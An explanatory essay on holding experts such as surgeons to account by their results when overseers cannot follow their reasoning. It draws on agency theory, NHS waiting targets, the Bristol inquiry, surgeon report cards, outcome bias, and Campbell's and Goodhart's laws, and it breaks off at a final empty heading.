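# Holding experts to account by their results when their work cannot be followed

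## What an overseer can see when the work cannot be followed

Holding experts to account by their results means judging them by what they deliver, not by how they reasoned or worked. Patients do this with doctors, and shareholders with company managers. It matters most where the person in charge could not follow the expert's reasoning even if they saw all of it, but still has to decide whether to leave the expert alone, pay for more of the same, or step in. Governments have tried this on a large scale by setting performance targets for public services, most thoroughly with the waiting-time targets for English hospitals.

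A health minister in England answers to Parliament for surgeons whose judgement the minister cannot assess. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of the hospital targets, describes a National Health Service (NHS) that broadly leaves decisions about treatment to doctors and has no directly elected body below the ministry. So a complaint about a surgeon can end up with a politician. One of the paper's cases is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where children who had heart surgery in the 1990s died at a very high rate. The official inquiry did not find that the staff were bad or uncaring, and the hospital did not try to hide the evidence. A minister can count deaths like these, even though a month of watching the operations would probably not have helped the minister judge the surgeons.

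### Two gaps between the overseer and the expert

Economists call the minister a principal and the surgeon an agent. In Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984), the principal first sets a rule that ties the agent's pay to whatever the principal will be able to observe. The agent then chooses among several possible actions, and the choice affects the welfare of both. This is hard mainly because the agent knows more than the principal, which can happen in two ways.

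In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot see what the agent does. A landlord, for example, cannot watch a tenant farmer all year, so the landlord takes a share of the crop instead of paying a flat wage, which gives the tenant a reason to work. The landlord can only partly infer the tenant's work from the harvest, because the harvest also depends on the weather. Formally, the result is a random variable whose distribution depends on the action. If the action alone determined the result, the principal could infer the action from the result and the problem would disappear.

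Hidden information, also called hidden knowledge, is a different problem, in which the agent acts on something that the principal has not observed. The principal may see the whole action but, in Arrow's words, "does not know whether it is the most appropriate one". Suppose the surgeon learns s about a patient and chooses treatment a, and the best treatment given s is a\*(s). With hidden action, the minister does not see a, whereas with hidden knowledge, the minister sees a but not s, and so cannot check whether a = a\*(s).

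Arrow lists the doctor under hidden action, since a patient cannot check how diligent the doctor is. For a minister, checking diligence is the easier half of the problem. A camera over the operating table would show whether the surgeon turned up, took care and stayed to the end, but not whether the patient needed the operation. Giving the minister the scans and notes would not help much either. The principal in the economists' models lacks a piece of information and could judge the action if somebody supplied it. The minister lacks the training to use that information, and so can have both s and a and still not know what a\* is.

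An overseer can feel equally uninformed when work is out of sight and when it is in plain view but too hard to understand. More watching helps in the first case but does almost nothing in the second, which is the case of interest here. Sharma (1997), in *Professional as agent*, argued that firms which hire professionals for knowledge-intensive tasks are in a different position from owners who hire a manager, the case that agency theory usually has in mind. The overseer also cannot solve the problem simply by studying harder. According to University of South Carolina course notes on an older paper of Arrow's, anyone who knew enough to evaluate medical advice would already know it and would have no need to buy it.

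### Process, output and outcome

That leaves the *results* of the work, meaning its outputs and outcomes. In a hospital unit that replaces heart valves, the *process* is how a surgeon decides that a patient needs a new valve and how the team operates. An *output* is something the unit directly produces and can count, such as 400 valves replaced in a year or 320 patients operated on within six months of joining the waiting list. An *outcome* is a change the work is meant to bring about, such as patients being alive a year later and able to climb the stairs.

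A *measure* is a recorded number that people take to stand for some part of the unit's performance, such as the share of patients who had their operation within six months, which here is 80 per cent. A *target* is a level of the measure that somebody tells the unit to reach, perhaps 95 per cent by next March, with consequences attached. For example, the chief executive might lose their job if the unit misses it. *Gaming* is meeting the target in a way that defeats its purpose. The unit could raise the share by doing the short, simple operations first and leaving the sickest patients to wait. A clerk could also game the target by falsifying the records, entering a later starting date for each patient.

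Donabedian (2005), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, a reprint of a 1966 paper, distinguished process from outcome in medicine and warned against oversimplifying the distinction. Care is a chain in which each end is also a means to a further end. A date for surgery is the end of the booking clerk's work and a means to the patient's recovery. Waiting times are part of this chain, and people classify them differently. *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery*, a review that follows Donabedian's scheme, classifies the timeliness of care as process. It makes more sense for a minister to treat waiting times as outputs, since anyone can count them without knowing how a surgeon thinks.

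An overseer can hold people to account for the quality of their reasoning and methods regardless of the result (*process accountability*), or for the result regardless of the method (*outcome accountability*, which in the research literature also covers outputs). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes a surprisingly heated argument between supporters of each. Supporters of process accountability say it is unfair and wasteful to make people answer for things beyond their control, since that rewards the lucky. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that pressure makes people find ways to control what seemed uncontrollable, and that process accountability can decay into ritual, with staff excusing poor results by saying they followed best practice. Most real systems mix the two, and laboratory experiments have tended to favour process accountability.

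The minister has less choice, because someone who cannot tell good surgical reasoning from bad cannot hold a surgeon to account for it without help. Results are therefore a fallback here, whatever their merits for an overseer who can choose.

### What government targets count

Governments generally say that they want outcomes. New Zealand's Public Finance Act of 1989 defines outcomes as the effects on the community of what the government produces or does, according to the country's Office of the Auditor-General. In Britain, the Treasury told departments in 1999 guidance that a performance target "should as far as possible be an outcome".

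The targets were slower to change. Since 1998, public service agreements had set out what each department was to achieve with its budget. *Measuring the Performance of Government Departments* (2001), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, sorted the targets in these agreements by type. Of the 387 targets for 1999 to 2002, only 15 per cent concerned outcomes. Another 27 per cent concerned outputs, 7 per cent inputs such as staff, and 51 per cent processes, a term used loosely for steps such as passing a law or setting up a programme. For 2001 to 2004 the government cut the number of targets to about 160 and the share concerning outcomes rose to 68 per cent, so the number of outcome targets rose from roughly 58 to 109.

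This was a real change, but it applied to whole departments rather than to the individual experts, such as surgeons, who do the work. Each of the main departments also published a delivery agreement, with the output targets on which the outcomes were supposed to depend. *Setting public service outcome targets* (Boyne and Law, 2005) examined the first local agreements, whose stated aim was also to set targets for outcomes, and found that just under half of the indicators measured outcomes.

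Health targets also mix outputs with outcomes. According to the Health Foundation's *Public service agreements (PSAs)*, the 1998 agreements included both an output, cutting NHS waiting lists by 100,000, and an outcome, reducing premature deaths. The UK government's *Spending Review 2020* gave the health department the "priority outcome" of improving healthcare outcomes. Its proposed measures included one-year cancer survival, but also the number of appointments in general practice and the share of patients waiting more than 52 weeks. The 2026–27 performance framework of NHS Wales includes three measures from which a minister could not learn whether treatment worked: the share of emergency patients who spend less than four hours in the department, the number of ambulances that take over 45 minutes to hand over a patient, and the share of cancer patients who start treatment within 62 days.

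Politicians also swap one output for another when it suits them. In Parliament in December 2001, an MP asked why waits in accident and emergency units were going up if the Treasury was putting ever more money into health. A Treasury minister replied about a different queue, saying that the government had cut waiting lists by 100,000, as it had said it would (Hansard, 2001).

Output targets have some advantages. A hospital has far more control over how many patients it operates on than over how many survive, and it can count operations soon after they are done. The National Audit Office accepts output targets for similar reasons, where outcomes are hard to measure or too far outside a department's control. Shorter waits also have value whatever the result of the surgery, because waiting itself harms people who are in pain or afraid.

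But outputs are mainly evidence about hidden action. They give some sign that the surgeons are working but almost none that they are choosing well, which is what the minister could not judge in the first place. An unnecessary operation adds as much to the count as one that saved a life. An overseer who turns to results because the reasoning is opaque, and then counts only outputs, still has almost no evidence of whether the experts' decisions are good.

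### The argument for falling back on results

The argument has three premises:

1. An overseer can see the results without being an expert.
2. The results reflect the quality of the work.
3. They go on reflecting it once people know that they will be judged by them.

If all three hold, the minister doesn't need to examine the surgeon's reasoning. The rest of this report examines whether they do hold, and they tend to fail for different reasons.

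The best defence of the idea that a layperson can see results comes from philosophy. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up Plato's question of whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Judging by track record seems circular, because it apparently takes an expert to know whether an expert was right. Goldman replied that a statement can be beyond a layperson at one time and obvious at another. Ordinary people cannot say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. In much the same way, a layperson can see whether a mechanic's repair gets a car running, or whether the medicine a doctor picked out of tens of thousands works. People who keep getting such things right are probably not guessing. Goldman thought that track records may be the best evidence a novice has, but admitted that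 novices can only occasionally get them.

In Goldman's medical case, a layperson sees the patient recover "faster than untreated systems do", but this takes a comparison with untreated cases as well as a look at the patient. Similarly, anyone can see that a patient has died, but an overseer needs a comparison to know that she would have lived under another surgeon. An overseer who makes that comparison is relying on the further claim that results reflect the quality of the work.

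Donabedian was ambivalent about that claim. He called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of medical care, but only after listing the problems with judging care by them: many other things affect whether a patient recovers, some outcomes take decades to appear, and a bad figure does not show where the fault lies. Arrow had gone further on the first problem in his older paper, where he wrote that food, housing and sanitation may matter much more than medicine at low incomes. A death rate like Bristol's could come from poor surgery or from unusually sick children, and an overseer cannot tell which from the rate alone.

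People also change their behaviour once a number can count against them. Bevan and Hood argue that anyone who governs by targets assumes that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole, and that gaming will stay tolerably low. They consider both assumptions demanding. Suppose a hospital reports that it has met its target. An overseer who does not know how honest the managers are cannot tell which of four things has happened. All may be well. The hospital may have met the target but neglected everything else. It may have met the target to the letter in a way that conflicts with its purpose. Or it may have missed the target and falsified the figures. Falsified figures also undermine the claim that a layperson can see results, since the overseer relies mostly on what the hospital has recorded.

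A minister who doubts these premises has other options. The easiest is to trust the profession, though this gives the minister no independent check. Arrow noticed that doctors' fees in no way depend on whether the patient recovers, contrary to what his theory would suggest. He attributed much of professional responsibility to a system of ethics that doctors absorb in training, backed by reputation and formal punishment. Sharma likewise counts self-control and control by the professional community among the restraints on professionals.

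The minister could instead ask other experts to examine the work. Donabedian describes studies in which a well-qualified colleague sat in on a doctor's work. The colleague can judge what the minister can't, but the minister must now trust the colleague, and Goldman warns that a whole field can share a bias that outsiders will have a hard time detecting. With fixed procedures, the overseer only has to check that surgeons follow them. But an expert still has to write them, and Patil and colleagues point out that heavy-handed process accountability can lead people to conform to defective practices.

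## Deciding whether the results can be judged at all

Before setting targets, a minister needs to know whether anyone can judge surgery by its results. Two writers on management sorted work using almost the same two questions: whether a manager can judge the work while people are doing it, and whether a manager can measure its results.

*Bureaucracy* (Wilson, 1989), a study of American government agencies, divides them into four kinds according to whether managers can see the work and whether they can see what it achieves. In a production agency, such as a tax office, managers can see both. In a procedural agency, they can see only the work. Wilson put a peacetime army here, since officers can watch soldiers drill without learning whether they would win a war. In wartime the army becomes a craft agency, because commanders cannot see most of what their soldiers do but soon find out who won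 the battle. In a coping agency, managers can see neither. For example, a head teacher cannot sit in on every lesson and has no good way to tell how much of the pupils' knowledge came from their teacher.

Ouchi had drawn up a similar table, mostly with companies in mind, in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). Wilson asked whether managers can observe the work, whereas Ouchi asked whether they understand it well enough to know which steps lead to success. In a tin-can factory they do, so a supervisor who sees people and machines following the right steps knows that good cans are coming out "even without looking". The owner of a fashion boutique does not know what makes someone good at buying dresses and could not write rules for it, but can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin, stock turnover and markdowns on leftover dresses. Managers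 could both check the steps and measure the results in the Apollo moon programme, but they can do neither in a company's research laboratory.

| | Managers can measure the results | Managers cannot measure the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can judge the work** | Production agency (Wilson); Apollo programme (Ouchi) | Procedural agency (Wilson); tin-can factory (Ouchi) |
| **Managers cannot judge the work** | Craft agency (Wilson); fashion boutique (Ouchi) | Coping agency (Wilson); research laboratory (Ouchi) |

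Craft agencies and boutiques fall back on judging by results. The minister is more like the boutique owner, since both can see the work but cannot judge it. But Ouchi put hospitals in a different group from boutiques. He thought that even the most dedicated attempts to audit many health workers would fail, because good performance is hard to define and people work in teams. Hospitals, like laboratories, therefore rely on what he called clan control. They select people carefully, and years of training give those people the profession's values as well as its skills. Whether a surgeon is more like the dress buyer or the research scientist depends on narrower questions about the results.

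### Can a layperson recognise a good result?

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers know what they are getting with petrol, can judge clothes by inspecting them in the shop, and can judge wine by drinking it (Dulleck and colleagues, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

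Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples, because the expert who does the work also decides what work to do. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that if a mechanic replaces a car's brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A patient also does well after losing a healthy appendix. Conversely, a toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected a wisdom tooth, because the tooth can start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

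This limits how much a novice can learn from track records, which work only for what Goldman calls *exoteric* statements, those that laypeople can check. "This operation will stop the pain" becomes exoteric within weeks, as the eclipse forecast will in 2130. "This patient needed the operation" may never become exoteric for the patient, who can see that the pain has gone but not whether it would have gone anyway.

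Laypeople can judge only part of an operation. A minister can count how many patients survive, but a surgeon who often operated on healthy people would have an excellent survival rate. The minister has to go back to experts to find out whether the operations were needed. Goldman thinks track records can help indirectly, since laypeople who have confirmed that a few experts are good can ask them about others. The minister is still trusting somebody's judgement, though on better grounds than a job title.

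### Does the result arrive in time?

An overseer cannot use a result that arrives after the decision has to be made, even if anyone could recognise it. Ouchi's research laboratory has this problem. The company can measure the eventual success of a discovery, but people may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to appreciate an obscure one, and by then the scientist has retired. The obvious remedy is to use an earlier result instead. In medicine, for example, an overseer might count the patients alive after 30 days instead of waiting ten years.

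A US job-training programme is a good test of this remedy. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the federal government paid for training for poor and unemployed people at more than 600 local centres. It judged the centres partly by trainees' employment and wages when they left the programme, and by their employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later. The training was meant to raise their earnings for much longer than that. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the short-run measures were "weakly, and sometimes perversely" related to the long-run benefits.

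Economists write Y₁ for what a person earns after training and Y₀ for what the same person would have earned without it. The benefit of the training is Y₁ − Y₀, but the centre's figures contain only Y₁. Suppose one trainee goes on to earn $400 a week and would have earned $390 anyway, while another earns $250 instead of $150. The first trainee makes the centre look better, although the training added only $10 a week to that trainee's earnings and $100 to the second's.

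Nobody can observe Y₁ and Y₀ for the same person, but an experiment can compare groups. At 16 of the centres, researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could have the training or to a control group that was barred from it for 18 months. Surveys recorded earnings and employment over 18 months and, for some people, 30 months. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011), a later study by the same three economists, analysed the adults in two ways.

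One analysis divided people into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, race, education and training centre. For each subgroup, it compared the average short-run measure with the gain from training that the experiment had found. The other analysis assumed that training leaves people's earnings ranking unchanged, so the median earner in the control group would have earned, with training, what the median earner in the group offered training did. Among women, the bottom fifth earned nothing in either group. From there up to the 90th percentile, the gain over 18 months stayed close to $800. If the assumption is right, women with high earnings gained about as much from the programme as women with modest earnings, so a woman's earnings are a very poor guide to how much the centre helped her.

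Neither analysis found that the short-run measures predicted the gains, and in some cases people who scored better on them had gained less. The economists also found little harm from *cream skimming*, in which centres pick the applicants most likely to make them look good. This makes sense if most applicants gain about the same amount.

The 16 centres had volunteered, after many others refused, and Heckman and colleagues call their results suggestive for the programme as a whole. Eighteen months is also not very long, but waiting longer would have solved only half of the problem. Participants' earnings ten years later would still be Y₁, their earnings with the programme, and the overseer would still have to estimate Y₀, what they would have earned without it.

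### Can the overseer trace the result to the person?

The same gap appears when an overseer wants to compare surgeons. A death after heart surgery may be the fault of the surgeon, the anaesthetist, the intensive-care nurses or nobody. Surgeons also treat different patients, and *risk adjustment* is the standard attempt to correct for those differences. Analysts use many patients' records to estimate each patient's chance of dying, based on facts such as age and other illnesses. They add up these chances for one surgeon's patients to get the expected number of deaths, E, and compare it with the observed number, O.

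Suppose two surgeons each lose four patients out of 100. If the first surgeon's patients each had a 2 per cent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths (E) is 2, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 2. If the second surgeon's patients each had a 5 per cent chance, E = 5 and O/E = 0.8, so the second surgeon did better than expected despite having the same raw death rate as the first.

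The correction can use only what is in the records. A database may show only that two patients have diabetes, while the surgeon who examines them can see that one case is far more severe. Turning the sicker patient away improves the surgeon's O/E without making the surgeon any better at surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two further reasons why surgeons might do this. Weak surgeons may do almost as well as good ones on easy patients, so operating on easy patients helps to hide their weakness. And even if the adjustment is right on average, it is imprecise, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals do little to improve it.

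Dranove and colleagues tested whether surgeons avoid sick patients in response to "report cards" on coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. New York published risk-adjusted death rates for each hospital from December 1990 and for each surgeon from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The economists used elderly Americans' insurance claims from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in these two states with changes elsewhere.

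They looked at two groups of patients: everyone who had a bypass, and everyone who went into hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had a bypass. Surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack, so the second group includes the people they turned away.

After the report cards were introduced, deaths within a year among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, in line with earlier studies that had credited the report cards with better care. But the patients having bypasses were also healthier than before. The economists judged how ill patients were by their use of hospitals in the year before surgery, which fell by roughly 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such fall. In a survey that the paper cites, 63 per cent of heart surgeons admitted that they now accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

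Heart attack patients who had already been in hospital during the previous year fared much worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 per cent, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 per cent. Their death rate rose by 0.82 points in one version of the analysis, but the other version found no clear effect. Healthier patients had more bypasses and benefited slightly. Hospital spending rose for both groups. One improvement was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may well have been the right place for them. Overall, the economists concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least at first.

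That qualification matters because the data cover at most the first four years. Over a longer period, poor surgeons might improve or give up, and patients might learn to use the figures. Some other change in New York and Pennsylvania could also explain the results, though sicker patients still had more complications when the economists compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. A later review, Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), adds a paper by Chen and Meinecke and concludes that report cards improve quality only when the public sees them, which is also when surgeons select patients. That conclusion is more favourable than Dranove and colleagues'. If it is right, the minister could keep the figures private to remove the reason to turn sick patients away, but this would also remove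 the pressure on surgeons to improve.

Anyone who looked only at deaths after bypass surgery would have thought the policy was working. An overseer can avoid this mistake by counting outcomes for everybody who might have needed the expert's help, including those the expert declined to treat. But the overseer can then no longer tell from the count who was responsible. If heart attack patients in one city do badly, the cause could be any of the city's surgeons, or the ambulance service.

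### Are there enough cases to separate skill from luck?

Even with perfect risk adjustment, a good surgeon can have a bad year. Suppose a good surgeon loses 2 per cent of patients, a poor one loses 4 per cent, and each does 100 operations a year on equally ill patients. The minister decides to investigate anyone with four or more deaths a year.

If the operations are independent, the chance of exactly k deaths in n operations is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p is the surgeon's death rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n operations. For the sound surgeon, the chances of zero, one, two and three deaths are about 13, 27, 27 and 18 per cent. These add up to 86 per cent, so the rule flags the other 14 per cent of sound surgeons. For the poor surgeon, the same four chances are about 2, 7, 14 and 20 per cent, so the rule misses 43 per cent of poor surgeons.

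The problem gets worse if poor surgeons are rare. With 90 sound surgeons and 10 poor ones, the minister would on average investigate about 13 sound surgeons and 6 poor ones, so more than two-thirds of those investigated would have done nothing wrong.

Moving the line doesn't help much with 100 operations, because it only swaps one mistake for the other. More operations do help, provided that the line is in a sensible place:

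| Operations per surgeon | Deaths that trigger an investigation | Sound surgeons flagged | Poor surgeons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 or more | 32% | 23% |
| 100 | 4 or more | 14% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 30 or more | 2% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 40 or more | almost none | 48% |

Over 1,000 operations, a sound surgeon can expect 20 deaths and a poor one 40. That gap is ten times as wide as before, but chance variation is only about three times as large, because it grows with the square root of the number of operations. A line at 30 deaths therefore separates the two groups well. If the minister instead multiplied the old line by ten, to 40 deaths, almost half of the poor surgeons would still escape, because a poor surgeon averages 40.

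At 100 operations a year, though, 1,000 operations take ten years. By then the surgeon may have improved with practice or declined with age, in which case the ten-year average won't reflect their skill at the start or now. The minister could instead pool the results of ten surgeons in the same unit and have 1,000 operations within a year. The pooled results could show that the unit is poor, but not who in it is responsible.

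People who judge experts rarely wait for 1,000 cases and often react to one. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, measured how strongly a single outcome affects people's opinion of a decision. In their first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

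The students may have suspected that the doctor had missed something, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment using bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Most of the people questioned after the first experiment said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings showed the bias.

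These were small groups of volunteers at one university, and many had seen both versions of a case, so they could repeat their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The bias was about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. People who said the outcome should not count also showed a bias of about 0.6 standard deviations.

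The minister should still consider outcomes, but without giving one case too much weight. In these experiments, the people judging knew everything the decision-maker had known, so they could learn nothing new about the decision from its outcome. A minister knows much less than the surgeon. Baron and Hershey accept that for someone in that position, an outcome is fair evidence and may be almost the only evidence there is.

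In the surgeon example, a poor surgeon's patient is twice as likely to die as a sound surgeon's, so one death doubles the odds that the surgeon is poor. If one surgeon in ten is poor, a death raises those odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, or from a probability of 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. That is enough reason to keep tracking the surgeon's results, but a very weak reason for dismissal. A minister who sets the threshold for dismissal before any deaths occur is less likely to be swayed by whichever case reached the newspapers.

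### Could one failure be too costly to wait for?

Collecting evidence from results means letting the results happen. In the example, a poor surgeon who does 1,000 operations will lose about 40 patients, 20 of whom would have lived under a sound surgeon. A minister can reduce these deaths by checking as the cases come in and stopping early if deaths mount quickly, but early checks rely on fewer cases, so the minister will more often accuse a sound surgeon. The boutique owner doesn't have this problem, because the worst a bad buyer can do in a season is leave the shop with a rack of unsold dresses.

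Ouchi uses the Apollo programme as an example of work where failure is too expensive to accept. NASA could easily tell whether the capsule had reached the moon and come back, and could have judged its engineers by that alone. Instead, to avoid even one failure, it had hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step of the flight.

It could do this only because engineers could specify every step in advance. The minister faces failures that may be just as unacceptable, but cannot tell whether the steps are right. Results cannot be the main safeguard in that situation. The minister can have other experts check risky decisions before anyone acts on them, or let a new surgeon start only with operations where a mistake is unlikely to kill.

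When the feared event is rare, a clean record is less reassuring than it looks. If the chance of disaster is p each time, the chance of getting through n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after 300 cases without a disaster, an overseer can be fairly confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 100. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, the overseer would need about 30,000 such cases. Work that people do only a few times a year will never produce that many.

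### Bristol: deaths that people counted

The results of the children's heart unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary met several of these tests fairly well. Anyone can recognise a child's death, most deaths came soon after the operation, and they could clearly be traced to one unit, if not to one person in it. The official inquiry estimated in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies under one had died after open-heart surgery at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died in a typical English unit. The deaths were in the records while the unit was still doing these operations.

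But a children's heart unit treats few babies in a year, and their conditions vary a great deal. After each bad run, people could reasonably say that the unit had been unlucky or had treated unusually sick children. That explanation may be true of each run and still be wrong about the whole series.

Bevan and Hood describe the staff at Bristol as "honest triers", who do not hide bad results but do not volunteer them either. The family doctor Harold Shipman, on the other hand, concealed his murders of at least 215 patients. Bevan and Hood contrast Bristol with St George's, a London hospital trust that twice reported its own failures after bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme. In 2000 it suspended the transplants itself, before the government had withdrawn its status as a transplant centre.

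An overseer cannot count on every hospital to behave like St George's. When surgeons are honestly doing their best, somebody outside has to read the figures, know how many deaths are too many, and have the power to stop the operations. The inquiry found confusion throughout the NHS about who was responsible for monitoring the quality of care. Several bodies could have looked into the deaths at Bristol, but each could believe that it was another's job.

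## What happens to a measure once people are judged by it

Suppose one of the bodies that could have investigated the deaths at Bristol had announced in advance that it would close any heart unit whose death rate was too high. The surgeons there could have lowered their rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest babies, and anyone reading the figures afterwards would have had to wonder which they had done. In the mid-1970s a psychologist and an economist each gave a reason to doubt that results still reflect the quality of the work once people know what depends on those results.

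### Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell studied how governments could find out whether their programmes worked. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed what he called "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States. The more people use a number to make decisions about society, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

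In one of Campbell's examples, from Texarkana, outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's score on an achievement test rose, and they turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought such tests might well be good indicators while teachers are aiming at general competence, but once teachers aim at the scores, the scores stop showing what pupils know and the teaching gets worse.

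Some American police departments came under similar pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. They could easily raise it by leaving complaints unrecorded. Officers could also bargain with a burglar they had caught in the act, who might get a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Campbell cites a researcher who believed that many of these confessions were false.

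### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper called *Problems of Monetary Management* in Sydney in 1975 (reprinted in 1984). He wrote in it that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Central banks at the time wanted to control inflation through something easier to steer, and they settled on the amount of money in the economy, which people can define more or less broadly. According to Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country chose the definition that had so far had the steadiest relationship with incomes, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions that central banks had chosen.

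Hacche gives a British example in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England paper. Hacche fitted equations to data from 1963 to 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. Broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest, grew faster than forecast in nine of the ten. In eight quarters the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen only about one time in twenty. The error for narrow money was that large in two quarters.

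Hacche's explanation was a 1971 reform, in which the authorities dropped their ceilings on bank lending and the big banks gave up their agreements on interest rates. Banks began to bid against each other for large deposits, which gave companies a new reason to hold money in them. Adding the interest rate on these deposits to the equations helped Hacche explain broad money. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls arguing in a 1969 note for a limit on what banks could bid. The banks' cartel had fixed the gaps between interest rates for decades, so nobody knew from experience what would happen when those gaps changed.

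Goodhart's law began with a case in which nobody needed to cheat. The banks were competing, which was the purpose of the reform. The case is weak evidence that a measure becomes unreliable when authorities use it to guide policy, because they had also changed the rules of banking and the oil shock soon followed. The pattern across countries is stronger evidence, but Goodhart himself describes his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation.

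### Strathern's wording, and two claims in one

Goodhart's law is best known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and took the idea from Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) had already put it almost as plainly, saying that a statistic which gives true readings when used for observation will give false ones when used for control.

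Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two things, such as money and incomes, whereas Strathern's is about any measure. Strathern also left out Goodhart's "tend to", which turned a tendency into a rule without exceptions. Her own example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students as more of them come to expect one. That could happen without any gaming. If every student really did reach the standard, the target would have achieved its purpose, but the grade would no longer help an employer choose between them.

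Goodhart and Strathern claim only that the measure stops being informative. Campbell adds that the activity being measured gets worse. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a clerk who changes the starting dates on a waiting list ruins the measure, but the patients may get the same treatment they would have had anyway.

According to Campbell, the US military in Vietnam had been publishing estimates of enemy casualties that nobody could verify or believe, so it switched to a more trustworthy measure, counting only the bodies left on the battlefield. But commanders also used the count to judge battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell thought this had contributed to the massacre at My Lai. Checking the figures would not have solved the problem, because even an accurate count would have rewarded killing.

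People have argued over whether Campbell's law or Goodhart's came first. Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, over a year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Jeff Rodamar concluded in 2018 that Campbell's came first, according to *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*. The order matters less than how similar their conclusions were, given that they worked from such different material.

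### A high score is partly luck

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms that people tend to group together as Goodhart's law. They call the simplest one *regressional*. An overseer who selects high-scoring work gets both good work and work that scored high because of lucky measurement errors.

Suppose a ministry scores hospitals. Each score M is the hospital's true quality G plus an error e:

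M = G + e

Let both G and e follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and the same variance, and let them be independent. One point is one standard deviation of true quality. A hospital scores 3, which fewer than 2 in 100 would do. Since quality and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the score, so the hospital's expected true quality is 1.5. In general, the expected quality is

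M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

The top of the ministry's list includes both good hospitals and lucky ones, even though nobody has gamed the measure yet. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure can avoid this unless the measure is exact.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, illustrates this problem with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls it the easiest of the four to beat. An overseer who knows roughly how large the errors are can mark the scores down. If the error variance equals the variance of true quality at every hospital, this halves all the scores and leaves the ranking unchanged. But small hospitals usually have larger errors. If the error variance at a small hospital is three times the variance of true quality, a score of 3 there implies an expected quality of only 0.75. A large hospital with a score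 of 2 and equal variances has an expected quality of 1, so it should rank higher.

Part of the decline Goodhart observed may have been regression to the mean. Central banks chose whichever definition of money had the steadiest record, and the steadiest of several records is usually partly the result of luck. The chosen definitions would probably have become somewhat less steady even if nobody had tried to control anything. But regression to the mean would not make them do worse than the rejected ones.

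### When the measure stops tracking the goal

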